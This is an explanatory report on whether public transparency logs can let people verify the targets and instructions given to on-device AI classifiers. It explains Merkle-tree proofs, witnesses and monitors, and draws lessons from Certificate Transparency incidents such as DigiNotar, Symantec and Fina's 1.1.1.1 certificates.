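# Can transparency logs let users verify what an on-device AI model has been told to look for?

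## What a transparency log can prove, and what settles what a model looks for

Many phones now run machine-learning models that inspect what passes through the device. One model may blur a nude photo before it opens, another may listen for the patterns of a scam call, and an assistant may follow written instructions that its user never sees. The company that supplies the software can change these models and instructions over the internet. A transparency log is a public, append-only list that lets outsiders detect whether an old entry has been removed or altered. Such logs have helped catch false website certificates for over a decade, and software makers have more recently begun to log apps and operating systems. Logging what a model looks for is harder, because a log usually holds fingerprints of files, which don't show what the files do.

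An overnight update could make a phone's nudity classifier also flag photographs of a banned political symbol. The owner would probably not notice unless the phone put a warning on the wrong picture. A researcher who had kept the old file could see that it had changed, but every bug fix also changes the file, and a few million altered numbers would not directly show that a category had been added. If the company sent the altered classifier to only a few hundred phones, a researcher elsewhere would have the ordinary version and find nothing.

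In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a provider's undisclosed change a silent update if it materially affects what users experience. They studied models that companies run on their own servers and found that none of nine providers published enough for an outsider to check that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. A model on a phone is somewhat easier to check, because its files are on hardware the user owns and someone can, with effort, copy them off and compare them.

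### Four things an update can change

What the phone does with a photograph depends on its program code, the model's weights, the targets and the response to a match. The code determines which images reach the model, and when. The weights are the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The targets specify what the system looks for, and can be a list of known items, a classifier's categories and thresholds, or written instructions. The response may be to warn the owner, block the photograph, or report the match to someone else.

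An update can change one of these without changing the others. A general image classifier may already compute scores for hundreds of categories while the app acts on only one, in which case adding the political symbol takes a line of configuration and no new weights. Lowering a threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 is an even smaller change. Changing "warn the owner" to "report the owner" leaves the targets the same, but is arguably the worst change of the three. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update even if the underlying model's weights stay the same. They also note that current AI rules apply mostly to the weights, while much of the change happens in the layers around them. A log that held only fingerprints of weights would miss those changes too.

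What people can verify also depends on the kind of target. In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) distinguish known harmful content, which a system can match against a list, from novel content, which usually requires a machine-learning classifier. They also distinguish blocking from reporting, and limit their own design to blocking known items. A person with access to the original items could check a list one entry at a time, but a classifier has no such entries to check.

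The company itself is the most obvious party that might make a covert change. An employee with access to the release system could do it without the company's knowledge, and so could a thief who had stolen the company's update-signing keys. A government could compel a change, either by secret order or openly, through laws like those that British and EU lawmakers have written or proposed for scanning private messages. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a defence of Android's public log by davek, one of the people behind it, lists insiders, supply-chain attackers and secret legal orders as the threats that logging should defeat. Thomas and colleagues describe such opponents with a term from cryptography, "covert adversary", which means one who will cheat but does not want to be caught. Logs offer little protection against anyone who doesn't mind being caught.

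### Hashes and the tree above them

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and any change to the file gives a different result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

An operator could simply publish a list of hashes, but then anyone checking a single file would have to download the whole list, and would need some way to know that the list had not changed since yesterday. A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing the hashes. Here is one for a log of eight entries, where H1 is the hash of entry 1, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together, and so on upwards to a single root hash:

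```
                    root
              /              \
         H1234                H5678
        /     \              /     \
     H12       H34        H56       H78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Changing entry 3 changes H3, which changes H34, H1234 and the root. The root therefore fixes the content and order of the entire log. The operator commits to all the entries by signing a checkpoint, a short statement of the log's size and root hash at one moment. A sample checkpoint in *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification, contains a log name, the number of entries (20,852,163), one root hash and the signatures.

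Now suppose a phone has received the file behind entry 3 and must check that the log contains it. The phone computes H3 from the file. The log's server supplies three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The phone then works upwards:

1. H3 and H4 give H34.
2. H12 and H34 give H1234.
3. H1234 and H5678 give the root.

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log. The three supplied hashes are the inclusion proof. The phone never receives the other seven entries, and it does not have to trust the server that sent the hashes, because a wrong hash would produce a root that doesn't match the checkpoint.

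Without some precaution, an attacker could present H1 and H2 joined together as though they were an entry, since their hash is H12 and H12 is in the tree. *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification of version 2 of Certificate Transparency (the public logging of website certificates), prevents this by requiring a zero byte in front of every entry and a one byte in front of every joined pair before hashing. It also specifies how to handle a log of n entries when n is not a power of two. The log builds one tree from the first k entries, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n, and another from the rest, then hashes the two roots together.

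The saving grows quickly with the size of the log, because doubling the log adds only one hash to the longest proof. Google's first log of its own Android apps held 1,797,152 entries when the company archived it in 2026. A tree with 21 levels covers up to 2,097,152 entries, so a proof for any entry needs at most 21 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 672 bytes. The hashes of all the entries would total about 57 megabytes.

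### Checking that nobody rewrote the past

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log at one checkpoint, but the operator could later publish a different history without that entry. A consistency proof addresses this by showing that a later log still contains every entry from an earlier one, in the same order.

Suppose someone kept the checkpoint from when the log had six entries. Its root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends H1234, H56 and H78 as proof that the first six are unchanged. Hashing H1234 with H56 must reproduce the old root. Hashing H56 with H78 gives H5678, and hashing H1234 with H5678 must reproduce the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, no value of H1234 could satisfy both checks. If the old log had four entries, the proof is just H5678, since H1234 was itself the old root. For a log of 1.8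 million entries, the proof never exceeds 22 hashes.

All this depends on someone having saved an old checkpoint where the operator can't change it. As Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains, an operator who tampers with a record can recompute the entire tree around it, and the new tree will be consistent with itself. The tampering can be detected only by comparing the new tree with the root hash saved earlier.

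### Two logs under one name

The operator can cheat more simply by keeping two properly built logs and showing one to the targeted phones and the other to everyone else. Under this attack, called a split view, every phone's inclusion and consistency proofs check out. Laurie and colleagues concede that their log-checking methods fail against it and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party, which is awkward for a technology meant to reduce trust.

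To catch an operator that shows different people different versions of a log, users must compare checkpoints over a channel the operator does not control. As Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh explain in *Fortress* (2026), if Alice and Bob compare checkpoints through the operator's own messaging service, the operator can alter them. Signing the checkpoints helps only if each has the other's authentic key, and in a messaging system the operator usually hands out the keys. Existing systems avoid this problem with either a trusted public bulletin board or gossip, in which participants exchange checkpoints over an outside channel. *Fortress* replaces both with users' own contact lists and an occasional face-to-face check, but its security proof assumes that every user is online in every round, and the paper does not present the scheme as ready for use.

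Most current work relies on witnesses, independent parties that sign a checkpoint only after checking that the log has not been rewritten. A witness needs few resources. The engineer Filippo Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that it stores only the latest checkpoint it has seen from each log and asks for a consistency proof whenever a new one arrives.

One witness is enough to show that the log it sees only grows, but ruling out a split view takes several witnesses and a rule for how many must sign. Valsorda's demonstration, a server that looks up people's encryption keys by email address, requires signatures from two of three named witnesses. Two conflicting logs would each need two signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, and an honest witness would refuse. Under a looser rule, such as accepting any three of ten witnesses, the operator could collect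 three signatures for one version and three different ones for another. To prevent this, Valsorda would make the operator regularly show the people reading the log signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight must share a witness with any group of three.

The overlap helps only if the shared witness is honest. Under a two-of-three rule, one witness willing to sign both versions is enough for the fraud, because the operator can show the victim a version co-signed by one honest witness and the public a version co-signed by the other. In Valsorda's demonstration, one of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, the organisation that runs the key server. Independence is limited more generally. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* counted 15 purpose-built witness devices held by trusted custodians, with one Google team, TrustFabric, responsible for the whole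 network.

### What the log adds to a signature

Phones already refuse updates that lack the manufacturer's digital signature, but a log is still useful because a valid signature shows only that whoever signed the file had the manufacturer's private key. In an example from transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*, a thief steals the key of an imaginary manufacturer, PhoneCo, and sends a malicious update to one chosen person. The phone installs the update because the signature is valid, and nobody at PhoneCo ever sees the file.

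If the phone also requires an inclusion proof, the thief has to add the malicious file's fingerprint to a permanent public list, where PhoneCo's staff can find an entry they did not make. The log does not stop the attack, but it makes the signing public. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, the 2026 announcement of its expanded Android logging, calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". The second term slightly overstates what an entry proves, since a thief who also had access to the log could add an entry the company never intended, though that entry would still be public.

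Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes a check in which the owner connects the phone to a computer, reads off a hash that represents the operating system, and runs a tool that fetches the missing hashes and prints OK or FAILURE. Few owners will ever do this, so the deterrent is the chance that one of the people targeted runs the check.

### The claim behind an entry

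Monitors, not witnesses, read a log's entries and raise the alarm over wrong ones. A monitor has to download the whole log because, as transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out, a log cannot prove that a search has returned every matching entry. An operator could leave incriminating entries out of the results. The same article warns that "lies can also be recorded in logs" and compares an unread log to shop security cameras that nobody watches, which are useful for working out afterwards how a theft happened.

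Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for a widely used logging program, defines four roles that help in analysing false claims. A claimant makes a claim, a believer acts on it, a verifier can find out whether it is true, and an arbiter responds if it is false. For website certificates, the claimant is the company that issues them, and it claims to have authority to certify a given key for a given domain. The believer is the browser. The verifier has to be the domain's owner, because no one else knows whether anyone asked for the certificate. The arbiter is the browser's maker, who can stop trusting the issuer.

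Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* divides PhoneCo's claim about a phone update into three parts: the update has a certain hash, it is the only update with that version number, and it works correctly and has no known avenues of attack. PhoneCo's own security team can check the first two against its records. To check the third, a security company has to take the update apart and look for malware.

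The claim "This classifier flags nudity and nothing else" also needs the security company, and is even harder to verify. Trillian's document requires that a claim be falsifiable and that a reader be able to derive it from the logged statement without further context. The nudity claim is falsifiable, because one photograph of a political symbol that triggers a match would refute it, but a verifier would have to think of trying that photograph. If the log entry holds only a hash and a version number, the claim fails the second requirement, because a reader can't tell from either what the classifier looks for. An operator can run such a log flawlessly, with honest witnesses and diligent monitors, without ever making a claim about targets that anyone could hold it to.

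### Commitments, reproducible builds and attestation

Three further tools can narrow the gap, and companies often combine them with logs.

A commitment is a published value, such as a hash, that fixes hidden content so that nobody can swap it unnoticed. Thomas and colleagues use one for a secret blocklist. The company running the list hashes the encrypted database, adds that hash to a Merkle tree, and gives each phone an inclusion proof, so that phones can check they all hold the same list without being able to read it. A plain hash hides only what people cannot guess. Valsorda rejects plain hashes of email addresses because anyone could hash likely addresses and look for matches. A short list of targets or a one-line instruction would be just as exposed unless the company mixed in a random secret value before hashing.

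A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the distributed file. Ordinary compilation often introduces small differences, such as build timestamps, which developers have to remove. The resulting claim, as the logging project Sigsum describes it, is that the hash is the output of a reproducible build whose source is in a named repository. Anyone can test that claim by rebuilding the file, and can then read the source instead of the unreadable file.

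Attestation is a hardware-signed report of the software a machine is running. It addresses a weakness in the Pixel procedure, in which the phone under suspicion supplies its own hash and, if sufficiently compromised, could supply a false one. The report is only as trustworthy as the chip and its maker's keys. Thomas and colleagues cite attacks on Intel's SGX, a protected area inside some processors, and call reliance on such hardware an unproven assumption for encrypted messaging.

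### Five questions for every case

Systems that go by the name of transparency differ a great deal in which of these pieces they have. Five questions sort them out.

1. *What does the log record?* The hash of an app file covers a classifier packed inside the app, and misses a list of targets that the app downloads the following week. A log of written instructions may leave out the code that decides when to use them.

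2. *Does everyone see the same record?* This is the matter of witnesses, gossip and bulletin boards. Without one of them, a targeted user may be looking at a private edition of the log.

3. *Does anyone read it?* Somebody has to download the entries, have a reason to care about them, and do it soon enough to matter. Valsorda adds a practical trap: an operator can hide recent entries from monitors by serving them an old checkpoint, so monitors should check the time at which the witnesses signed.

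4. *Can a reader tell what an entry means?* transparency.dev compares several logs on this point. In the log for the Go programming language, anyone can check that no version of a package appears with two different hashes. In the firmware log for a small security device, the USB Armory, anyone can rebuild the software and compare. AI models fare worse even with everything published. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) concludes that transparency in language models, unlike in open-source software, does not remove the need to trust the developer, and that openness also makes attacks on the models more successful. For a scanner that criminals want to evade, that second finding is a serious argument for secrecy.

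5. *What happens after a bad entry?* With website certificates there is an arbiter with real power, because browser makers can stop trusting an issuer and its customers can go elsewhere. TrustFabric's list of arbiters for PhoneCo consists of PhoneCo's own security team, a regulator, the technology press and security companies. None of the outsiders on that list can withdraw the update themselves, and an owner who no longer believes PhoneCo has to buy another phone.

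## Certificate Transparency: how public logging exposed bad certificate authorities

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser needs evidence that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. A certificate provides this evidence. It is a signed file that links a domain name, such as google.com, to a public key. Certificate authorities sign these files and are supposed to check first that the applicant controls the domain. Every browser trusts a list of authorities and accepts a certificate from any of them for almost any domain.

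A bank may buy all its certificates from one careful authority, but an attacker who tricks or breaks into a different authority gets a certificate for the bank's website that browsers accept just as readily, and nobody has to tell the bank. Before public logging, the attacker could show the false certificate only to the intended victims, whose browsers would report a secure connection.

### DigiNotar, 2011

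This happened to Google through DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip* (2012), the security firm Fox-IT's report to the interior ministry, dates the intruder's first entry to 17 June 2011. The intruder reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar's staff noticed on 19 July, after they repaired a routine check and it found certificates that did not match the company's records. They revoked the ones they could find, called in outside help, and by the end of the month believed the problem was solved, but they had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com.

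For weeks, someone used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Investigators could estimate the scale only because many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's server received these checks for the fake Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian. Fox-IT treats the figure as a very rough guide to the number of people, since several can share an address.

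The attack became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted on a Google support forum about a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome applied an extra check, beyond what the standards required, to certificates for Google's own sites. Browsers without that check had no basis for rejecting the certificate, and Chrome would probably have accepted a fraudulent certificate for an Iranian newspaper's site.

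The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted the company did the same. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not say that the list was complete. The intruder had compromised all eight certificate servers, and DigiNotar generally kept its log files on those servers, where Fox-IT found signs of tampering. A suspicious log entry might point to a false certificate, but Fox-IT could not rule out others just because the logs had no sign of them.

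### A signed promise from the log

Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs that the authorities issuing them can't edit. *Certificate Transparency* (2013), by the Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper, describes the method. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, released it that June as RFC 6962 and labelled it experimental.

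The authority usually first sends a draft of the certificate, called a pre-certificate, to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a dated promise to add the entry within a set time. The authority copies the timestamps into the finished certificate, which the website presents to every visitor. The browser checks the logs' signatures and refuses the connection if the certificate has too few valid timestamps.

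A timestamp is weaker than an inclusion proof because a dishonest log could issue a timestamp and never add the certificate. But it is quicker to get, since the authority doesn't have to wait for the log to update its tree. Anyone who has kept a timestamp can later demand the proof, and a log that can't produce it has broken a signed promise.

The logs do not check whether a certificate is genuine. Anyone can submit one that traces back to a known authority. Laurie explains this rule in a draft of the protocol's second version as a defence against spam. A log therefore timestamps a false certificate from a trusted authority as readily as a real one. The people named in the false certificate can then find it, and RFC 6962 leaves their response to "existing business mechanisms", which in practice has mostly meant complaining to the authority and the browser makers.

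Attackers could ignore the logs until browsers rejected unlogged certificates, and it took more than a decade for that to become general practice. On 1 January 2015, Chrome began requiring logging for Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority checks the applicant's legal identity as well as its control of the domain. Chrome extended the rule to all newly issued certificates in April 2018, and Apple introduced its own requirement that October. Mozilla followed in February 2025, when Keeler announced in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025) that Firefox 135 would require, in effect, two timestamps.

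### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, one of Symantec's certificate brands, issued a pre-certificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the public logs, where Chrome had required certificates of this type to be recorded since January (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, 2015). Symantec had created it during an internal test. It was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think that any user was at risk.

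Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google's engineers went back to the logs and found several more questionable certificates with "a few minutes of work", as Sleevi wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015). On 6 October they passed these to other companies that maintain lists of trusted authorities. Symantec looked again, and on 12 October it announced a further 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, almost two years before Chrome required the same of all certificate authorities.

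On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported finding about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities by searching the logs for the words "test" or "example". In its account, *Issue T*, Symantec traced 127 of them to CrossCert, a South Korean partner that it had allowed to issue certificates in its name. Thirty-one were still valid, and the newest dated from the day before Ayer's post.

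Symantec cut off CrossCert's access the same day and revoked the 31 certificates the next day. Symantec's software had flagged the suspect requests, but CrossCert's managers had authorised staff to override the flags. Audits also failed to catch the problem. The latest audit covered July 2015 to June 2016, and all 127 certificates dated from before June 2012 or after June 2016. CrossCert had also cut that audit's scope to save money, and the auditor, Ernst & Young's Korean firm, did not mention this in its report.

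Other authorities began searching too. On 27 January, Rowley's *Test Certificates* (2017) gave the results of a similar search by DigiCert, a competitor of Symantec. Rowley told readers the same day to ignore some of the results. The list included certificates marked "For testing purpose only", a phrase the industry's rules allow, so someone who knew the rules still had to check any suspicious wording found in a log.

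As Chrome's developers kept asking questions, the number of certificates involved rose from 127 to at least 30,000, according to their March 2017 notice, *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. The journalist Hanno Böck reported that month that the larger number covered roughly everything Symantec's partner companies had issued, so it is not a count of proven fakes. Google complained that nobody had properly supervised these companies. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading, eWEEK reported, and objected that Google had singled it out when several authorities were involved.

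Mozilla credited Symantec with closing the partner programme quickly but rejected its defence that audits had been an adequate safeguard. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* reports that another partner, Certsuperior, had given untrusted staff access to the system for issuing certificates and had used an unlicensed auditor before 2016. Mozilla concluded that only luck had kept CrossCert's failures from recurring elsewhere. Audits or Symantec's own reports revealed many of the other failings on Mozilla's list, but log searches in 2015 and 2017 set off the two big investigations.

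Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out two steps for removing trust in Symantec's certificates. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject those issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which Symantec had been required to log every certificate. Chrome 70, due that October, would reject the remaining certificates issued by Symantec's old infrastructure. Mozilla planned matching steps for Firefox in May and October. Symantec chose to sell its certificate business to DigiCert. The final step was planned for 21 months after Ayer's post because the browser makers wanted to give websites time to replace their certificates.

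### Later removals

Chrome has since dropped several other authorities. On 27 June 2024, Dickson announced Entrust's removal in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (2024), citing six months of publicly disclosed incident reports. On 30 May 2025, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) that it would also remove Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary because they had repeatedly broken rules and failed to make promised improvements.

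Chrome now also uses the logs to enforce such removals. It rejects certificates from Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock if their earliest log timestamp falls after 31 July 2025, but the rule doesn't affect older ones. An authority writes the start date on a certificate itself and can backdate it, as Symantec did with one certificate around the end of 2013. Mozilla's rules allowed backdating unless the purpose was to evade a technical control. The timestamp comes from the log, so an authority can't avoid the cut-off by backdating a certificate unless a log operator helps it.

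Public records were much less effective against eMudhra, an Indian authority. In April 2025 it issued eight signing certificates whose private keys were tiny numbers, one of them 4 (shenetworks, *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*, 2026). Anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates, and six of the eight could sign certificates for websites. Nobody noticed for about 18 months.

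The certificates had been in a public database of certificate authorities that Böck regularly scanned with badkeys, a tool for finding weak keys. According to *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (2026), someone suggested in November 2025 that badkeys check for small private keys. Böck agreed and already had the key for d=4 on a laptop, but had not added it to the scan.

A researcher reported the flaw on 17 October 2026, and Chrome immediately blocked the eight affected keys. eMudhra decided to leave the global web certificate business, but it did not convince Google that the problem was limited to those keys. The Chrome Root Program therefore announced in *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that Chrome would also reject certificates under eMudhra's last trusted root if their earliest timestamp fell after 16 November.

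### What carries over to a model's targets

Browsers enforced logging by refusing unlogged certificates. A phone could likewise require an inclusion proof for every new classifier or list of targets, and this is the easiest part to copy. It would be harder to have someone independent set the rule. Google could be strict with Symantec because Symantec was a separate company. A phone maker that supplies both the classifier and the operating system would be setting a rule for itself, and could remove it in a later system update.

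Google's staff needed no special skill to see that the pre-certificate of September 2015 was wrong, because the log entry contained the name google.com in plain text and they knew what Google had ordered. Each domain owner has only a few names to watch for and a selfish reason to do it, although Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, still overlooked false certificates for its address 1.1.1.1. No one owns a model's targets the way a company owns its domain names. When a change affects every phone a little, each phone's owner has a reason to leave reading the log to someone else.

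If a phone maker published its categories as plain text, a political party could spot its symbol as quickly as Google spotted its domain, and anyone could search the list as Ayer searched for "test". Written instructions to an assistant would be just as readable. Known illegal images are harder to check, because nobody can publish them and a hash means little to someone who doesn't already have the image.

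A plain-text list would not solve a further problem with classifiers. A browser compares the domain name in a certificate with the address the user is visiting, so it acts on the same text that people can read in the log. The word "nudity" beside a classifier only describes it, and the phone runs the weights even if the description is wrong. Weights are more like eMudhra's keys, where the fault was in the numbers themselves. But a tiny key is trivial to find once someone thinks to look for it, and no comparably simple check exists for a classifier whose category has been widened.

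On a phone, app stores come closest to having the power that browser makers had over Symantec, because Google or Apple can remove another company's app if that company lied about what its classifier looks for. If Google or Apple supplies the classifier itself, a regulator or court would have to impose the penalty, and neither is likely to move as fast as Chrome, which acted against eMudhra's keys within days.

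## Where Certificate Transparency failed: the unnoticed certificates for 1.1.1.1

In September 2025 Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without its permission. All twelve were in the public logs, and the first had been there for more than 18 months.

1.1.1.1 is the address of Cloudflare's DNS lookup service, which turns a website's name into the numerical address a device connects to. Whoever answers these lookups can see which sites a person visits and send that person to the wrong ones. Cloudflare therefore offers encrypted lookups and proves the service's identity with a certificate. The certificate has to contain the address itself, because a device must connect to the service before it can look up any names.

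### From the first certificate to the first alarm

Fina issued the first certificate on 18 February 2024 and revoked it 33 minutes later. It issued the last on 26 August 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it was testing its own systems and made a mistake when entering the addresses.

The certificates fit that account because they list domains such as test1.hr and ssltest5, and at least one names a fictional company, TEST D.D. Fina revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour and four more within six weeks. The other three were still valid when outsiders noticed them. Searching the logs for the word "test", as Ayer did to catch Symantec's Korean partner in 2017, would have found the certificates much sooner.

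| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025, 05:23 | Someone posts about a suspicious certificate on Hacker News, a technology forum |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through HackerOne, which handles its security reports, and misjudges it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | A second report arrives by the same route, and Cloudflare misjudges that one too |
| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's engineers pick up a report from a public mailing list |
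| 3 September, 12:16 | Cloudflare notifies Fina, Microsoft and an EU trust service provider |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:13 to 06:33 | Fina revokes the last three |

It took more than two days for the news to reach the right people at Cloudflare, even though the evidence was already on a public forum. Within eleven hours of their finding out, Microsoft was blocking the certificates.

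Cloudflare runs logs itself, as well as a monitor that warns customers about new certificates for their domains. It admitted three faults in how it had monitored certificates for its own domains and IP addresses. Its alerts did not work for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were too crude for a company with so many names and legitimate certificates, and staff could not review them all by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all its domains. Attackers have most to gain from impersonating large organisations, which also have the most legitimate certificates, making a false one harder to notice.

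### Why Cloudflare called it luck

Browsers refuse certificates that lack timestamps from the logs, but most programs that make DNS lookups don't check for these timestamps. Fina's certificates would have worked just as well against those programs if Fina had kept them out of the logs. In its explanation, Fina mentioned publication in the logs as though it were part of the mishap. Cloudflare replied that logging a test certificate is not an error, and called the detection "a lucky one".

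Microsoft's list of trusted certificate authorities included Fina, but the lists used by Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not. An attacker would also have needed a certificate's private key and a way to intercept traffic between a user and Cloudflare. Fina said it had kept the keys in its own systems and destroyed them, but Cloudflare can't verify this. Cloudflare searched historical routing records and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic meant for 1.1.1.1, but an attacker on the victim's own network would not appear in those records.

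*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a Mozilla mailing list on 3 September, described the three valid certificates. Mozilla's Ben Wilson replied that Firefox had never trusted Fina, which may help explain why so few people had been watching it. By the end of the next day, readers of the list had found a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2 (an address registered to Oracle), others for private internal addresses, and some with spaces inside a domain name, and one contributor said a full list would take a while.

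According to DigiCert, Chrome's root programme has since required authorities to log every website certificate by 15 June 2026. That rule would not have applied to Fina, which was not on Chrome's list of trusted authorities. A phone maker's log would have a similar gap wherever the phone accepts unlogged files, such as a list of targets sent as an ordinary download.

### Whether monitors show everything

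Most domain owners can't read the logs themselves. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) calculated that from June 2018 even the smallest set of logs that would suffice grew by about 28 gigabytes a day. Owners therefore rely on third-party monitors. The paper tested whether five of these returned every unexpired certificate for a given domain.

They searched for the 1,000 most popular websites and for 5,000 others drawn at random from the top million. Nobody has a complete list of a domain's certificates to check against, so they pooled the results from all five monitors and counted what each one missed. For the top 1,000 sites, the best monitor, Censys, missed 12.6% of the pool, and Google's missed 52.3%. The monitors did much better on less popular sites, where Censys never missed more than 1%, but Google's still missed between 6.7% and 22.2%.

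In *Reliability of Monitors*, Kimura (2023) asked a public mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem of monitors missing certificates. Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, answered that there was no credible evidence of a serious problem. SSLMate's monitor, Cert Spotter, had missed 47.1% of certificates in the test of the top 1,000 sites. Ayer said the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results, and that some of the certificates they called missing would never have worked in a browser. Ayer also said they could not produce any valid, properly logged certificate that Cert Spotter lacked.

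A later experiment partly supports Ayer. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) queried six monitors about 4,000 domains every day for 52 days in early 2020 and collected 964,050 distinct certificates. Every monitor failed to return some of them at some point, with the share ranging from 8.4% to 65.7% depending on the monitor. Cert Spotter had 310,078 of these lapses but eventually returned every certificate. It had given the user an error message in 244,713 cases, and the rest were delays, nearly all of two days or less.

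Other monitors had worse faults. Facebook's monitor lost certificates when it split long results across pages, and never returned 384,560 of them during the trial. Entrust's took up to 34 days to show 99% of the new certificates it found, and its search was case-sensitive. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker could request a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which a browser would accept but a search for the ordinary spelling would miss. Both studies are several years old, and Google has since suspended its monitor, but the faults resemble Cloudflare's. Li and colleagues found that in 2018 the monitors run by Google, Facebook and SSLMate compared searches only with the name fields, not the separate field for IP addresses.

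A phone maker's log would be far easier to read in full than the web's certificate logs. Google's first log of its own Android apps held fewer entries in total than the certificate logs gained in a single day in 2018.

### When the log itself breaks

In June 2021 Cert Spotter raised an alert about a log called Yeti 2022 because the Merkle tree that Cert Spotter had rebuilt from the first 65,569,149 entries had a different root hash from the one the operator had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The operator reported that a single bit had changed before it signed the checkpoint, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray. Ayer flipped each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn and found that flipping the lowest bit of the first byte gave a hash that fitted the signed tree.

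The operator could not repair the log. To match the signed root, it would have needed a certificate that hashed to the wrong value, and nobody knows how to make one. Signing a corrected root for the same number of entries would have given the log two roots for one size, which monitors treat as evidence of tampering. The operator stopped accepting new entries, and browsers planned to stop relying on the log.

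Seven logs had failed before Yeti without affecting web users. Ayer explains that Chrome and Apple require at least two timestamps from logs that were approved when they issued them, and at least one must come from a log that is still approved. A certificate therefore still works if one log fails. The same rule limited the damage in 2020, when an intruder compromised a log's private key and could have forged its timestamps. Browser makers kept counting that log's timestamps towards the total, but a forger would still have needed one from a log that was still approved, which would have published the certificate.

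Failures of several logs at once would be more serious. Feisty Duck, in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, noted that five organisations ran the logs holding most of the world's certificates, and doubted that the system was ready for wider breakdowns or a deliberate attack. When Chrome began accepting logs with a new design, it still required at least one timestamp from a log of the old design in case the new software failed everywhere at once, as DeBlasio (2025) explained on Chrome's behalf in *Discussion*. Chrome also requires each log to be available 99% of the time, with entirely correct contents and no missed deadlines for adding certificates, according to Acer (2025) in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*.

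Ayer's reassurance depends on having several logs to choose from. If a phone maker used a single log for its updates and a bit flip ruined that log, the phones would have to refuse updates or skip the check until the maker set up another.

### Two views of a log, and who would notice

A dishonest log could help an attacker by issuing a timestamp for a false certificate and then leaving it out, or by showing different users different versions of the log (a split view). Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, surveyed the major browsers and found none that asks a log for an inclusion proof. Browsers avoid these requests because they would slow browsing and reveal to the log which sites the user visits.

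Gossip between browsers could expose a split view, but Treitz still classes it as an academic proposal. It would also miss a false certificate that a log left out of every version, because all the checkpoints would agree. Some monitors have compared checkpoints, and Li and colleagues saw no sign in 2018 that logs were showing them different versions. That is weak evidence of what a log might show to one targeted browser.

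Chrome does something else. It takes a small sample of the timestamps its users receive and checks that Google knows of the matching log entries. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced plans to extend this from people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection to everyone who had not turned protection off. By default, Chrome now sends a partial fingerprint that could match several certificates, and uploads the full details only if Google does not recognise the timestamp and should. Chrome does no auditing for users who turn its Safe Browsing protections off, as DeBlasio confirmed in 2023 in a discussion begun by Wang (2022), in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*

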